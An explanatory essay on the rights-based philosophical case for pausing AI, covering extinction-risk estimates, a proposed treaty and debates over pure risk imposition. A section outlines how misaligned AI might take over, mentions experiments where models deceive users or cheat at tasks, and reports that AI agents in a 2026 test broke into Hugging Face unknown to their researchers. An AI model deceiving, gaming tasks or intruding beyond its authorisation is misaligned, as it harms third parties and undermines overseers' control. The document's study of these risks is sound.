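# Exposing Everyone to Extinction Risk Without Consent: The Rights-Based Case for Pausing AI

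## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The rights-based case for pausing artificial intelligence is a position in moral philosophy and AI policy. Its supporters hold that companies building ever more capable AI systems expose every living person to some chance of death without that person's consent, and must therefore stop until they have everyone's consent or the danger has gone. Unlike many other calls for caution, this position lets a supporter accept that advanced AI would probably do a great deal of good and still deny that anyone may take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

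Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the idea with a taxi ride. Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who also writes on global catastrophes, puts the reader in the back seat with two close relatives. A ship is waiting, and the bridge across a canal has begun to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Doing so would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger declines. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the company's GPT-5 model, and finds three differences between him and the driver:

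- The passengers know the odds. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds that a new AI model brings catastrophe.
- The stakes are far larger on both sides. GPT-5 might do much more good than five saved minutes, but the people at risk number eight billion instead of four.
- The driver asks his passengers. Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

Häggström thinks all three differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The failure to ask for consent clearly does. The unknown odds could be lower than 1% as well as higher, so they count against the company only if, as Häggström holds, a developer must show that the risk is small before releasing anything. It is harder still to show that the larger stakes strengthen the duty, because they include a chance of curing diseases, while the driver gains only five minutes. Philosophers mostly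 disagree here about whether a large enough benefit would justify imposing the risk.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no disaster followed, but Häggström objects to the broader practice of pushing ahead with ever stronger models, and he finds one precedent for it. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, though their written report, from 1946, ends by calling further work highly desirable. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge in 1945 did not know this, and they went ahead without asking the rest of the world.

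### The argument step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows. Each step faces a question of its own.

1. **Developers of advanced AI create a real chance of killing everyone.** Is the chance real? Experts' estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty.
2. **A person has a right not to be exposed to such a chance without permission.** Does exposing someone to a risk wrong them if no harm follows? And how much risk may people impose on each other anyway, given that every driver imposes some? Human rights law may or may not already contain a protection of this kind.
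3. **Nobody has given permission.** What would count as consent from eight billion people? A veto for each person and a majority vote give very different answers.
4. **Expected benefits do not replace permission.** Can a large enough benefit justify the risk without consent? The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and the sick and the poor may have a claim of their own to fast progress.
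5. **So development must stop until people give permission or the risk is gone.** Does that bind a developer who expects a rival to build the same system anyway? And how does a pause fare if one ranks it by its results?

In this debate, a *risk imposition* is an act that gives other people a chance of harm they did not choose, whether or not the harm occurs. *Extinction risk* is the probability that an action leads to the death of all human beings. Many of the odds people quote are for broader kinds of catastrophe. A *constraint* is a moral rule against doing something to people that holds even when breaking it would produce more good. A *consequentialist standard* ranks actions only by how good their expected results are.

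A change to the taxi case shows how a consequentialist standard differs from a constraint against endangering people without their permission. Suppose the car is also carrying a donor heart, and the patient who needs it will die unless it arrives in the next few minutes. Jumping the bridge now causes 0.04 expected deaths (1% of four lives) and saves 0.99 expected lives. By the consequentialist standard, the driver should jump whatever his passengers say. Under the constraint, he has to ask them and brake if they refuse. The rights-based case applies this kind of constraint to AI developers.

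A *pause* is a halt or limit on building more capable AI, either temporary or lasting until stated conditions are met. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a detailed plan for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that many operations. The coalition would also track AI chips and prohibit some research, but people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades.

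They drew on a public statement from late 2025, whose tens of thousands of signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The five-step argument is less strict. Either safety or public approval would be enough to end the pause, because people may accept a danger that remains, and a developer who has removed the danger needs no one's permission.

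### Who makes it

Häggström makes a less strict version of the argument, which does not rely on a right that no benefit could outweigh. He doubts that the medical rule of informed consent can apply to projects that affect everyone, and asks for democratic consent instead. He also declines to say how large the benefits would have to be to justify the risk. He concludes that the companies' course is "morally impermissible" because of the combination of the size of the danger, the lack of any meaningful guarantee against it and the missing democratic mandate. He thinks the companies should stop, and since they probably won't if asked, governments should make them, first in the United States and then through binding international agreements.

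Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, also addresses governments. In February 2026, he told the AFP news agency that it was "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being (Fortune, 2026). According to TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a written summary of a podcast interview, he also said that the companies do this "without our permission", which makes his argument one about rights. His proposed remedy, however, addresses safety and leaves out permission. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had called on the industry to pace its progress, Russell said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that lifts only for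 developers who can demonstrate the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers and drug companies must.

Others make the complaint more briefly. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern machine learning, also speaks of Russian roulette, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has described building superintelligence as an experiment on people who cannot give informed consent, and protest groups such as PauseAI campaign for an international halt.

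Some people who doubt the danger share part of the complaint. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the forecasts of doom are mostly guesswork. But in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she said that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compared AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crash.

### How AI could kill everyone

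Häggström breaks the case for extinction risk into claims about ability and motive. He argues that it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world, because humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent thing possible, and because thinking is information processing, which does not need a brain. He adds that developers could build such a machine in the not-too-distant future, but concedes that this claim is much more open to debate. The timing depends largely on whether AI systems take over AI research, since each generation could then speed up the development of the next.

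The argument holds that such a machine may end up with goals very different from the ones its makers wanted, and may put them ahead of human welfare. Researchers call the task of preventing this *alignment*. Two older theoretical ideas support the worry. One is that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence. The other is that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Scher and colleagues add that today's developers don't write a model's goals into it by hand. An automated process sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the system would do in a situation unlike its training. If such a system became powerful enough to push humans aside, it could cause human extinction to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

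Häggström rejects the common objection that a program without a body can only produce text. He argues that AI agents already have access to the internet and its tools, and that a persuasive system could get people to do its physical work. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, listed some ways AI could do harm: causing chaos just by talking to people, designing viruses, and carrying out devastating cyberattacks.

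The claim that AI could become able to kill everyone looks plausible if no date is attached. The claim that it would be motivated to do so rests partly on theory and partly on experiments in which today's models deceive their users or cheat at their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this. These experiments are evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control what they build, but they fall far short of showing that an AI would kill everyone, and nobody has been able to test a system capable of doing so.

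### What odds people give

The best-known estimate from the head of a laboratory is Amodei's 10–25%, from a 2023 interview. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him describing the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and the figure includes deliberate misuse by people, organisations and states. So it is not an estimate of extinction risk, although according to TeamDay's summary, Russell cited Amodei for a 25% risk of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–30% for Elon Musk, the head of xAI. Scher and colleagues report that Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but they give no number for him.

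More specific figures came in September 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that after Coxon's resignation Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Asked about a 10% chance within a decade, Hinton said the estimate was not unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chance at more than 50% over the same period, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*.

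In December 2024 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed a wider group, researchers who had published at leading venues. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business paper Portfolio, describes the survey. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% a year earlier. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, and the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The respondents also disagreed widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them said 1% or less and another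 quarter said 25% or more.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yann LeCun, like Hinton and Bengio a pioneer of neural networks, at the other end, with an estimate below 0.01%. In a study that The Irish Times cites, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century. Véliz thinks they are probably nearer the truth than the pessimists. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a newer project in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. However, low forecasts may already allow for governments stepping in, so they are poor evidence that intervention is unnecessary.

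Other critics object to the focus on extinction. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Some suspect the warnings are marketing. Russell replies that Altman was warning of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed and before he had anything to sell.

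The rights-based argument does not depend on experts agreeing on a probability. The taxi passenger refuses at 1%, and most researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the danger, broadly defined, higher than that. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. But someone who accepts LeCun's figure of one in ten thousand can reject the first premise, unless even that risk is too much to impose on everyone.

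### Break-ins during testing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents began to expose outsiders to risk on a much smaller scale. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek text of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI disclosed in late July that during a test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running the test. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says that 700 agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in and that they did it to solve a problem.

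These break-ins are real cases of a developer's experiment affecting third parties who had not agreed to it. OpenAI's researchers could not have asked Hugging Face for permission, because they did not know what their agents were doing. The break-ins also support Häggström's warning a year earlier that testing a model before release is not safe in itself, because the testers have to run it. They are not, by themselves, evidence of extinction risk, since the agents were trying to get through a test. The harm also differs in kind, because a company can discover an intrusion, repair the damage and seek compensation, and no one could do any of this after an extinction.

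## Does exposing someone to a risk wrong them if no harm follows?

A man enters a stranger's bedroom while she sleeps, puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He never does anything like it again, and she never finds out. The second step of the rights-based case depends on her having a complaint against him. If she has none, it is hard to see what complaint anyone has against an AI company for imposing a risk of extinction that has so far caused no harm.

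Philosophers call this a *pure* risk imposition, a phrase that Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In his version the sleeper is a housemate, and Bowen sets aside the harms that could follow if she found out, such as being terrified, buying a lock or moving out. Those harms are real, but a complaint based on them would disappear if the man kept quiet. Likewise, if the wrong of exposing people to AI risk lay in their fear, a company could avoid it by hiding the risk from the public.

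Almost everyone agrees that the man acts wrongly, but whether he wrongs *her* is less clear. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, finds several signs that he infringes one of her rights: no amount of fun for him could justify his act, a bystander could use force to stop him, and the state could punish him. Not everyone agrees that these are signs of a rights infringement.

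### Only actual harm counts

One answer is that she has no complaint because she is as well off as if he had stayed at home. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, makes a similar argument about American lawsuits over dangers that have not yet injured the people suing. Scheuerman concludes that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests, and that private defendants should not have to pay for it. This view is also common in legal thinking. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, quote several scholars who treat actual harm as a requirement of tort law, the branch of law that makes people pay for injuries they cause.

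Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" shows the appeal of this view. As Zimmerman (2006) describes it in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She says that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. What she owed her neighbour seems to depend on what happened when she turned on the stove, which nobody could have known beforehand.

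The view that exposing someone to a risk wrongs them only if harm follows has trouble with the case of a man who points a revolver with one bullet in it at a woman and pulls the trigger. Up to the click, he does exactly the same thing whether the chamber is empty or loaded, and it seems odd that luck alone should decide whether he has wronged her. A defender of the view can reply that, even if he hasn't wronged her, she may fight back because he might be about to kill her, and the state may punish him because reckless people are dangerous. This explains the force and the punishment fairly well. But if she learned the truth years later, she would surely think he owed her an apology, and the reply gives her no grounds for one. The law's reluctance to award damages when no harm follows doesn't help the view much either, since a person can have a claim to an apology, or to be left alone, without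 having a claim to damages.

### Risk as a harm

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, considers a driver speeding down a residential street, a drunk surgeon and a sleep-deprived pilot, in cases where nothing bad happens. She argues that the risk is itself a harm. People want not to be at risk, and on some theories of wellbeing, frustrating a person's desires makes her life worse even if she never learns of it. On this view, the sleeping woman is worse off than she would have been, and an ordinary right against harm covers her case.

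Bowen has two objections. The first is that people mostly want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury, so if no injury comes, they have lost nothing they wanted for its own sake. Similarly, if Dan wants snow only so that he can ski, and he never gets to the slopes, the snow does him no good.

The other objection is arithmetical. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance, and the shock itself is a harm of 100. If risk is harmful in proportion to its size, the first person suffers a harm of 50 from the risk alone and the second a harm of 25. If both then get the shock, their total harms are 150 and 125, though they have suffered the same thing. Finkelstein replies that the actual harm absorbs the risk harm, so both totals are 100. But then, as Bowen points out, the shock makes the first person worse off by 50 and the second by 75,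 and it is strange that the same shock should do more or less damage depending on the earlier odds.

Zhou still defends the desire-based account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, while admitting that it is unpopular. The arithmetic looks hard to dispute. But the rights-based case doesn't need risk to be a harm. Someone who reads your diary and puts it back undamaged has wronged you even if nothing comes of it.

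### A right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. This right protects even people who never come to harm, so the man infringes it when he pulls the trigger, whether or not the gun fires. McCarthy thinks the same right also covers harm itself, with no need for a separate right against being harmed, because knowingly harming someone is imposing a risk of harm on her with a probability of one.

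The right not to be put at risk is not absolute. If you are away on holiday and I need a little of your medicine to save my life, I may take it, but I must compensate you afterwards. McCarthy applies the same reasoning to risk. Infringing the right is permissible if the person at risk consents, or if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on her, which he measures by multiplying the harm by its probability. The fun of playing Russian roulette on someone never comes close to outweighing that burden, even if she is unharmed.

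Thomson herself rejected a right of this kind, partly because it turns everyday acts such as driving into infringements. Smith objects that making toast carries a minute chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, so on McCarthy's view it infringes the neighbour's right, yet a liking for toast is enough to justify the infringement. Rights would then be very easy to override. McCarthy replies that a tiny infringement needs only a tiny justification, and that anyone who finds this shocking may still be thinking of rights as absolute.

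Smith then asks the reader to imagine 100,000 revolvers with one bullet among them. Picking one at random and firing it at a sleeper carries a risk of about one in 600,000, yet nobody may do it for a slice of toast. He concludes that what matters is whether the death would need special explanation, not how probable it is. The sleeper's death would need none, because the bullet has to be in some chamber. Making toast would kill a neighbour only if there were also something like faulty wiring or a gas leak, which would have to be part of the explanation. On Smith's account, each person has a right that others not act in ways that would make that person's death one of the normal results.

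A right against risk is the most useful of these answers for the case against AI developers, because it gives the sleeping woman a complaint at the moment of the click. In McCarthy's version, though, a large enough good can outweigh that right. He allows that some burdens may be so heavy that nothing outweighs them, but he doesn't show that a risk of death is always one of them.

### Fewer safe options

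The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone wrongs her by limiting her choices. He compares it to laying a trap. As Bowen explains the argument, a trap takes away a walker's option of stepping in that spot, even if she never goes near it or learns it is there. Enough traps would leave her no worthwhile path, and a person with too few worthwhile options isn't fully in charge of her own life.

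Oberdiek's autonomy account fits walkers better than sleepers. Bowen asks which option the man with the revolver has removed. He risked taking away all the woman's future choices, but he took none of them. The account also has trouble with babies and people with advanced dementia, who have little or no autonomy to lose, though playing Russian roulette on them is plainly wrong. Oberdiek's defenders might say that the man took away the woman's option of sleeping safely in her own bed. Perhaps he did, but that loss seems minor compared with having a gun held to her head. Parr and Slavny (2019) raise a more general version of this doubt in *What's Wrong with Risk?* If killing someone is wrong, risking killing her should be wrong for a closely related reason, and they think neither the harm account nor the autonomy account provides one.

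People can't avoid extinction risk, so imposing it on them can limit their autonomy. But autonomy alone can't be the basis for a right that is supposed to belong to all eight billion people, because that includes newborns, who aren't yet autonomous.

### Whose estimate counts?

Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher (and not the co-author of *Negligence Without Harm*), raised a problem for the idea that risk is something done to a person. Suppose the world is determined, so that earlier causes fix every event. Then the way the man spun the cylinder had already settled which chamber would come up. Since that chamber was empty, anyone who knew all the facts would have put the chance of a shot at 0, and it is unclear that the woman was ever in danger. According to an essay in *Lex Loci 2013* (2013), Finkelstein thinks this matters only if the final outcome is the only kind of harm that counts. But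 that leaves open where the figure of one in six comes from and, if it comes from somebody's ignorance, whose ignorance matters.

The probability of harm could be a frequency. A revolver with one of its six chambers loaded, spun before each pull, fires on about a sixth of the pulls. *Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler 2003) argues that risk in this sense gives no normative basis for regulation. For AI there is also no frequency to measure, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Analogies don't supply one, because they conflict. No new technology has ever killed everyone, but many species have done badly after meeting a more capable one.

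In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines a gun wired to a lottery machine so that it fires at Adam if ball 13 comes up, and a perfect predictor who foresees that it won't. Stefánsson responds in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* by suggesting that we measure objective risk by the judgement of an ideal reasoner who knows as much as it is possible to know. He accepts that if such a prediction is possible, Adam was never at risk. This preserves the idea of objective risk in a deterministic world, but it makes the sleeping woman's complaint depend on whether anyone could in principle predict where the spinning cylinder would stop. The proposal helps even less with AI, because although an ideal reasoner's estimate might exist in principle, no developer or government has access to it.

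The remaining option is to define the risk by the evidence people actually have. Oberdiek relies on what a reasonable person would believe given that evidence. Rowe objects that one person's belief can't set back another person's interests. This is a good objection to calling the risk a harm, but a weaker one to saying that the man breaches a duty, because a duty can depend on what the evidence shows. Anyone who examined the revolver fairly would put the risk at one in six, so Perry's problem can be answered in the bedroom case, where reasonable people would agree on the risk.

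Informed estimates of the chance that AI causes disaster run from below 0.01% to above 50%. This disagreement doesn't defeat the claim that developers wrong everyone, because it doesn't give developers permission to impose the risk. Similarly, if gunsmiths disagree about whether an old revolver is loaded, nobody may fire it at a sleeping person while they argue.

To reach a very low estimate of the risk, someone also has to be nearly sure that the pessimists are wrong. Suppose she thinks the 0.01% estimate is nine times as likely to be right as an estimate of 10%. Averaged with those weights, the risk comes to about 1%, which is the risk Häggström's taxi passengers refuse. But anyone can invent a frightening number, so the weights have to depend on the quality of the reasoning behind each estimate, and there is no agreed way to grade forecasts of something that has never happened. Smith's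 test doesn't require a number, but people will still disagree about how it applies. Those who think developers can't control what a superintelligence would want will say that extinction would need no special explanation, while optimists will say that a great many things would have to go wrong first.

Disagreement about the odds probably doesn't defeat the claim that developers expose people to a risk. It is a bigger problem for weighing that risk against AI's benefits. The exact odds hardly matter for the man with the revolver, because he has nothing worthwhile to gain, but they matter a great deal for a company that might cure diseases.

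### Is the developer's own estimate enough?

Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, yet Anthropic keeps building more powerful systems. A critic might try to skip the question of what other experts think and argue that Amodei is acting wrongly by his own estimate.

The number does support a charge of disregard. In another of Rowe's examples, which Stefánsson retells, Beth fires at Adam believing that she has loaded one live round, but it is a blank. Her mistake doesn't excuse her. Someone who takes what he believes is a one-in-ten chance with other people's lives, without their permission, shows disregard for them even if there is no real danger. He also can't defend himself by calling the danger imaginary, since he believes it is real.

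An executive's own estimate of the risk doesn't show that he has infringed anyone's right. A man might sincerely believe that his bedside lamp has a one-in-ten chance of blowing up the street, and switch it on to read. He would be appalling, but his neighbours would never have been in danger. Similarly, two companies might train the same model in the same way, one run by a person who says the risk of extinction is 10% and the other by a person who says it is 0.01%. If the stated estimate were enough, the first company would infringe the rights of eight billion people and the second nobody's, though both exposed everyone to the same danger. Executives would also have a strong incentive to stop thinking about the danger, or at least to stop talking about it.

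Amodei's number covers more than extinction, and it applies to the whole industry's AI rather than to Anthropic's next model. He could even believe, without contradiction, that his company lowers the total risk, but that defence depends on what its rivals would do.

The estimate is still evidence. The head of a laboratory knows things that outsiders don't, and calling his own product dangerous is at least awkward for him, although some people suspect it is good marketing. A high number from him should raise a reasonable person's estimate of the risk, but it can't settle the matter alone.

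### When nobody is left to complain

With most dangers, people can live together without agreeing on the odds. A factory owner who thinks his chimney is harmless and a neighbour who thinks it is poisoning her don't need to settle who is right, provided he has to pay if she falls ill. McCarthy generalises this into a rule that whoever imposes a risk must fully compensate the other person if the harm occurs, and owes nothing otherwise. The person at risk is then no worse off either way, so the guarantee already compensates them for the risk. McCarthy calls it a "truly delightful feature" of the rule that nobody needs to know the probability. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his underlying idea, that people are liable for the risks they impose, against the objection that it conflicts with negligence law.

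This arrangement already works less well when the victim dies, since only her family can be compensated. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so people who can't agree on the odds can't rely on compensation instead.

The harm-only answer handles extinction risk worst. Its defender can say that if an AI kills everyone, its maker has wronged everyone. But on this view nobody has a complaint beforehand, because nobody has been harmed yet, and nobody is left to complain afterward. The defender can reply that people may act to prevent the harm, like the woman who grabs the gun before it fires. But stopping a killing that only *might* happen means acting on a risk, so the odds matter again, along with the disagreement about them. Any wrong that people can still object to must therefore lie in the exposure itself, judged on the evidence available at the time.

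Experience won't show who was right either, at least not in the way that accident records eventually settle arguments about cars and chimneys. Any inquiry into an extinction risk will find that extinction did not happen, because otherwise no one would be left to hold the inquiry. This is true whether the odds were one in six or one in a million. People can still learn from near misses and smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026, and these may be the only accident record they ever get.

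## How much risk may be imposed without permission?

A woman who drives to the shop exposes cyclists, schoolchildren and other drivers to a small chance that she will lose control of the car and kill them, and none of them has agreed to it. If people have a right never to face a risk of death without their permission, however small the risk, she may not drive. An airline pilot may not fly, because the plane might crash into somebody's house, and a pedestrian may not go out, because a driver who swerves to miss him might hit someone else.

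Thomson rejected a right against risk partly because it would forbid almost everything, and this is the main objection to the second step of the rights-based case. A man may well wrong a sleeping stranger by pulling the trigger on a chamber that turns out to be empty, but the right he infringes can't be one that forbids almost everything. Anyone who invokes a right against risk to oppose AI development has to say which risks it forbids and show that the risk from AI development is among them.

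The size of a risk doesn't settle on its own whether one person may impose it on another. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, according to *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019), and about three in every 1,000 accidents kill someone. Motorists therefore accept a roughly 1% chance of being in a fatal crash at some point. Häggström's taxi passengers refuse a risk of the same size, but they would run all of it in a few seconds to save five minutes, while the motorist spreads it over decades and gets a lifetime of travel in return.

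### The paralysis argument

The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen think the drive to the shop is much harder to defend than you would expect from the chance of a crash.

1. The drive may well change which people come to exist. Each car slightly delays others on the road, and some of those drivers will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can decide which of about 200 million sperm reaches the egg.
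2. A child who exists because of the drive will go on to affect other people, and so will that child's descendants. Some people will die in crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others will survive because somebody else was at the wheel. Over time the deaths could run into the thousands or even millions, and so could the rescues.
3. The woman has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues. By a consequentialist standard, the two cancel out. Under a constraint against harming people they don't, because the reasons against causing a death are stronger than the reasons for preventing one.
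4. If she stays at home, people will still die in crashes, but she will only have allowed those deaths. People who believe in constraints generally think that allowing a death is less bad than causing one.
5. So she should stay at home, and in general do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to a bet. A box holds two magic dice, and anyone who shakes it wins a dollar. A low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. They think that, on the usual views about constraints, you may not shake the box, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. The woman's drive has the same structure, with groceries in place of the dollar.

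They don't want anyone to stop driving. They find the conclusion absurd and think it shows that something is wrong with the usual constraints. They prefer to avoid it by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the far future, which could give the woman strong enough reasons to leave the house. This doesn't help supporters of the rights-based case much, since an AI developer who hopes to make the far future better could appeal to the same duty.

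D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, prefers the philosopher Unruh's reply that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the act raises somebody's risk of harm *ex ante*, meaning before anyone knows the outcome. The drive's effects on future births don't raise anyone's risk in this sense, because an unforeseeable chain of events is as likely to prevent any particular person's death as to cause it. Only the ordinary risk of a crash remains, and that does raise the cyclist's chance of dying.

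An AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone also raises each living person's chance of dying, unless it would cut their risk of dying from other causes, such as disease. Whether such a gain could justify the danger without consent is a further question. But someone can accept Unruh's reply and drive to the shop while still objecting to what AI companies do.

### Having children

D'Alessandro worries mainly about AI systems whose developers teach them strict moral rules. He points out that some familiar rules count against having children, so a powerful system that followed them might conclude that humanity should die out.

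One such rule gives far more weight to harms than to benefits. Parents cause every pain and pleasure their child feels, so if pains count for much more, having her is wrong unless the pleasures are vastly greater. Another rule requires consent, but every child will suffer serious harms that she can't agree to before she exists, whereas not conceiving her infringes none of her rights. D'Alessandro cites quite a few philosophers who accept that having children is wrong.

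Supporters of a pause cannot comfortably rely on a consent rule strict enough to forbid every risk from AI. The same rule would also forbid having children, and humanity would then die out in little more than a century.

Defenders of a right against risk can reply that parents don't make a child worse off by having her, because otherwise she wouldn't exist, whereas AI developers endanger people who are already alive. But this assumes that harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. MacAskill and Mogensen note that many philosophers reject that account of harm, and their impression is that it appeals mostly to consequentialists. So people who believe in a right against risk are less likely than others to accept this defence of parenthood. They would do better to leave the definition of harm open and say that the right forbids worsening a living person's prospects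 without her permission. That right would still apply to AI development but not to having children.

### A floor for tiny risks

It also still covers the cyclist, so the right needs a further limit. The simplest is to exempt risks so improbable that people may ignore them. Häggström changes his taxi case so that the driver proposes a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ (one in a million trillion trillion) chance of a fatal accident. He wouldn't object, since he runs a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street. He thinks crossing a street is even more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, and recalls the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. If GPT-5 had only a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, he would hardly give it a thought.

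If only risks below 10⁻³⁰ could be imposed without permission, almost nothing people do would qualify, so the threshold must be higher. Häggström tries one in a million. Across eight billion people, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for a single product. He takes this number very seriously but doesn't conclude from it alone that nobody may take such a risk. The calculation resembles Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God's existence, which multiplies a possibly small chance by an enormous prize, and decision theorists still disagree about whether such reasoning is sound.

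Counting future people greatly increases the expected deaths from an extinction risk. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into ten billion expected deaths. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume humanity spreads through space, even a 10⁻³⁰ risk means trillions of expected deaths. Crossing a street would then be forbidden. Anyone who wants to treat some risks as small enough to impose has to leave out most possible future people or refuse to multiply probabilities by deaths in extreme cases. Häggström now thinks that arguments against AI don't need to count future people, because people alive today may be in danger within years.

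D'Alessandro has two objections to any floor. The number will be arbitrary, and critics will be able to call it too high or too low. A floor also doesn't help in choosing between two acts that both exceed it, even if one threatens a thousand people and the other all of humanity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), gives an example of the harm a limit can do if it is too low. He argues that activists in the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear power so expensive in the name of safety that the world burned more fossil fuel instead, creating the conditions for today's climate crisis.

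MacAskill and Mogensen argue against a single floor by imagining a button. Pressing it gives you a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just below the floor. You are about to press it when you learn that it could kill a million people, with the same probability. They think you clearly need to reconsider. If so, the floor has to fall as the number of possible victims rises, and for a risk to all eight billion people it would have to be very low.

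It is harder than it looks for a believer in individual rights to explain why imposing a small risk of death on a million people is worse than imposing it on one. Each of the million faces the same risk as the single victim did, so each one's complaint seems no bigger. D'Alessandro describes a view associated with the philosopher John Taurek that takes this reasoning further and denies that a million deaths are a greater harm than one. A rights theorist who finds that hard to believe can add up the risks, as Häggström does to get 8,000 deaths, but that is consequentialist reasoning. Extinction allows another explanation, because it would also kill each person's children and friends and end everything she hoped would outlast her. That makes her complaint bigger than one about only her own death, without adding up risks across people.

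### How the risk compares with traffic

By MacAskill and Mogensen's figure, about 100 people die on American roads every day. In a population of roughly 340 million, that gives the average American about a one in 3.4 million chance of dying on the road on any given day. The table converts several estimates of AI risk into the time it would take an average American to face the same risk from traffic.

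| Chance of death | Time on American roads with the same risk |
|---|---|
| One in a million (Häggström's example) | about 3 days |
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit for AI) | about 11 months |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, for AI by 2100) | about 35 years |
| 1% (the taxi jump) | about 93 years |
| 10% (median of the AI Impacts survey) | about 930 years |

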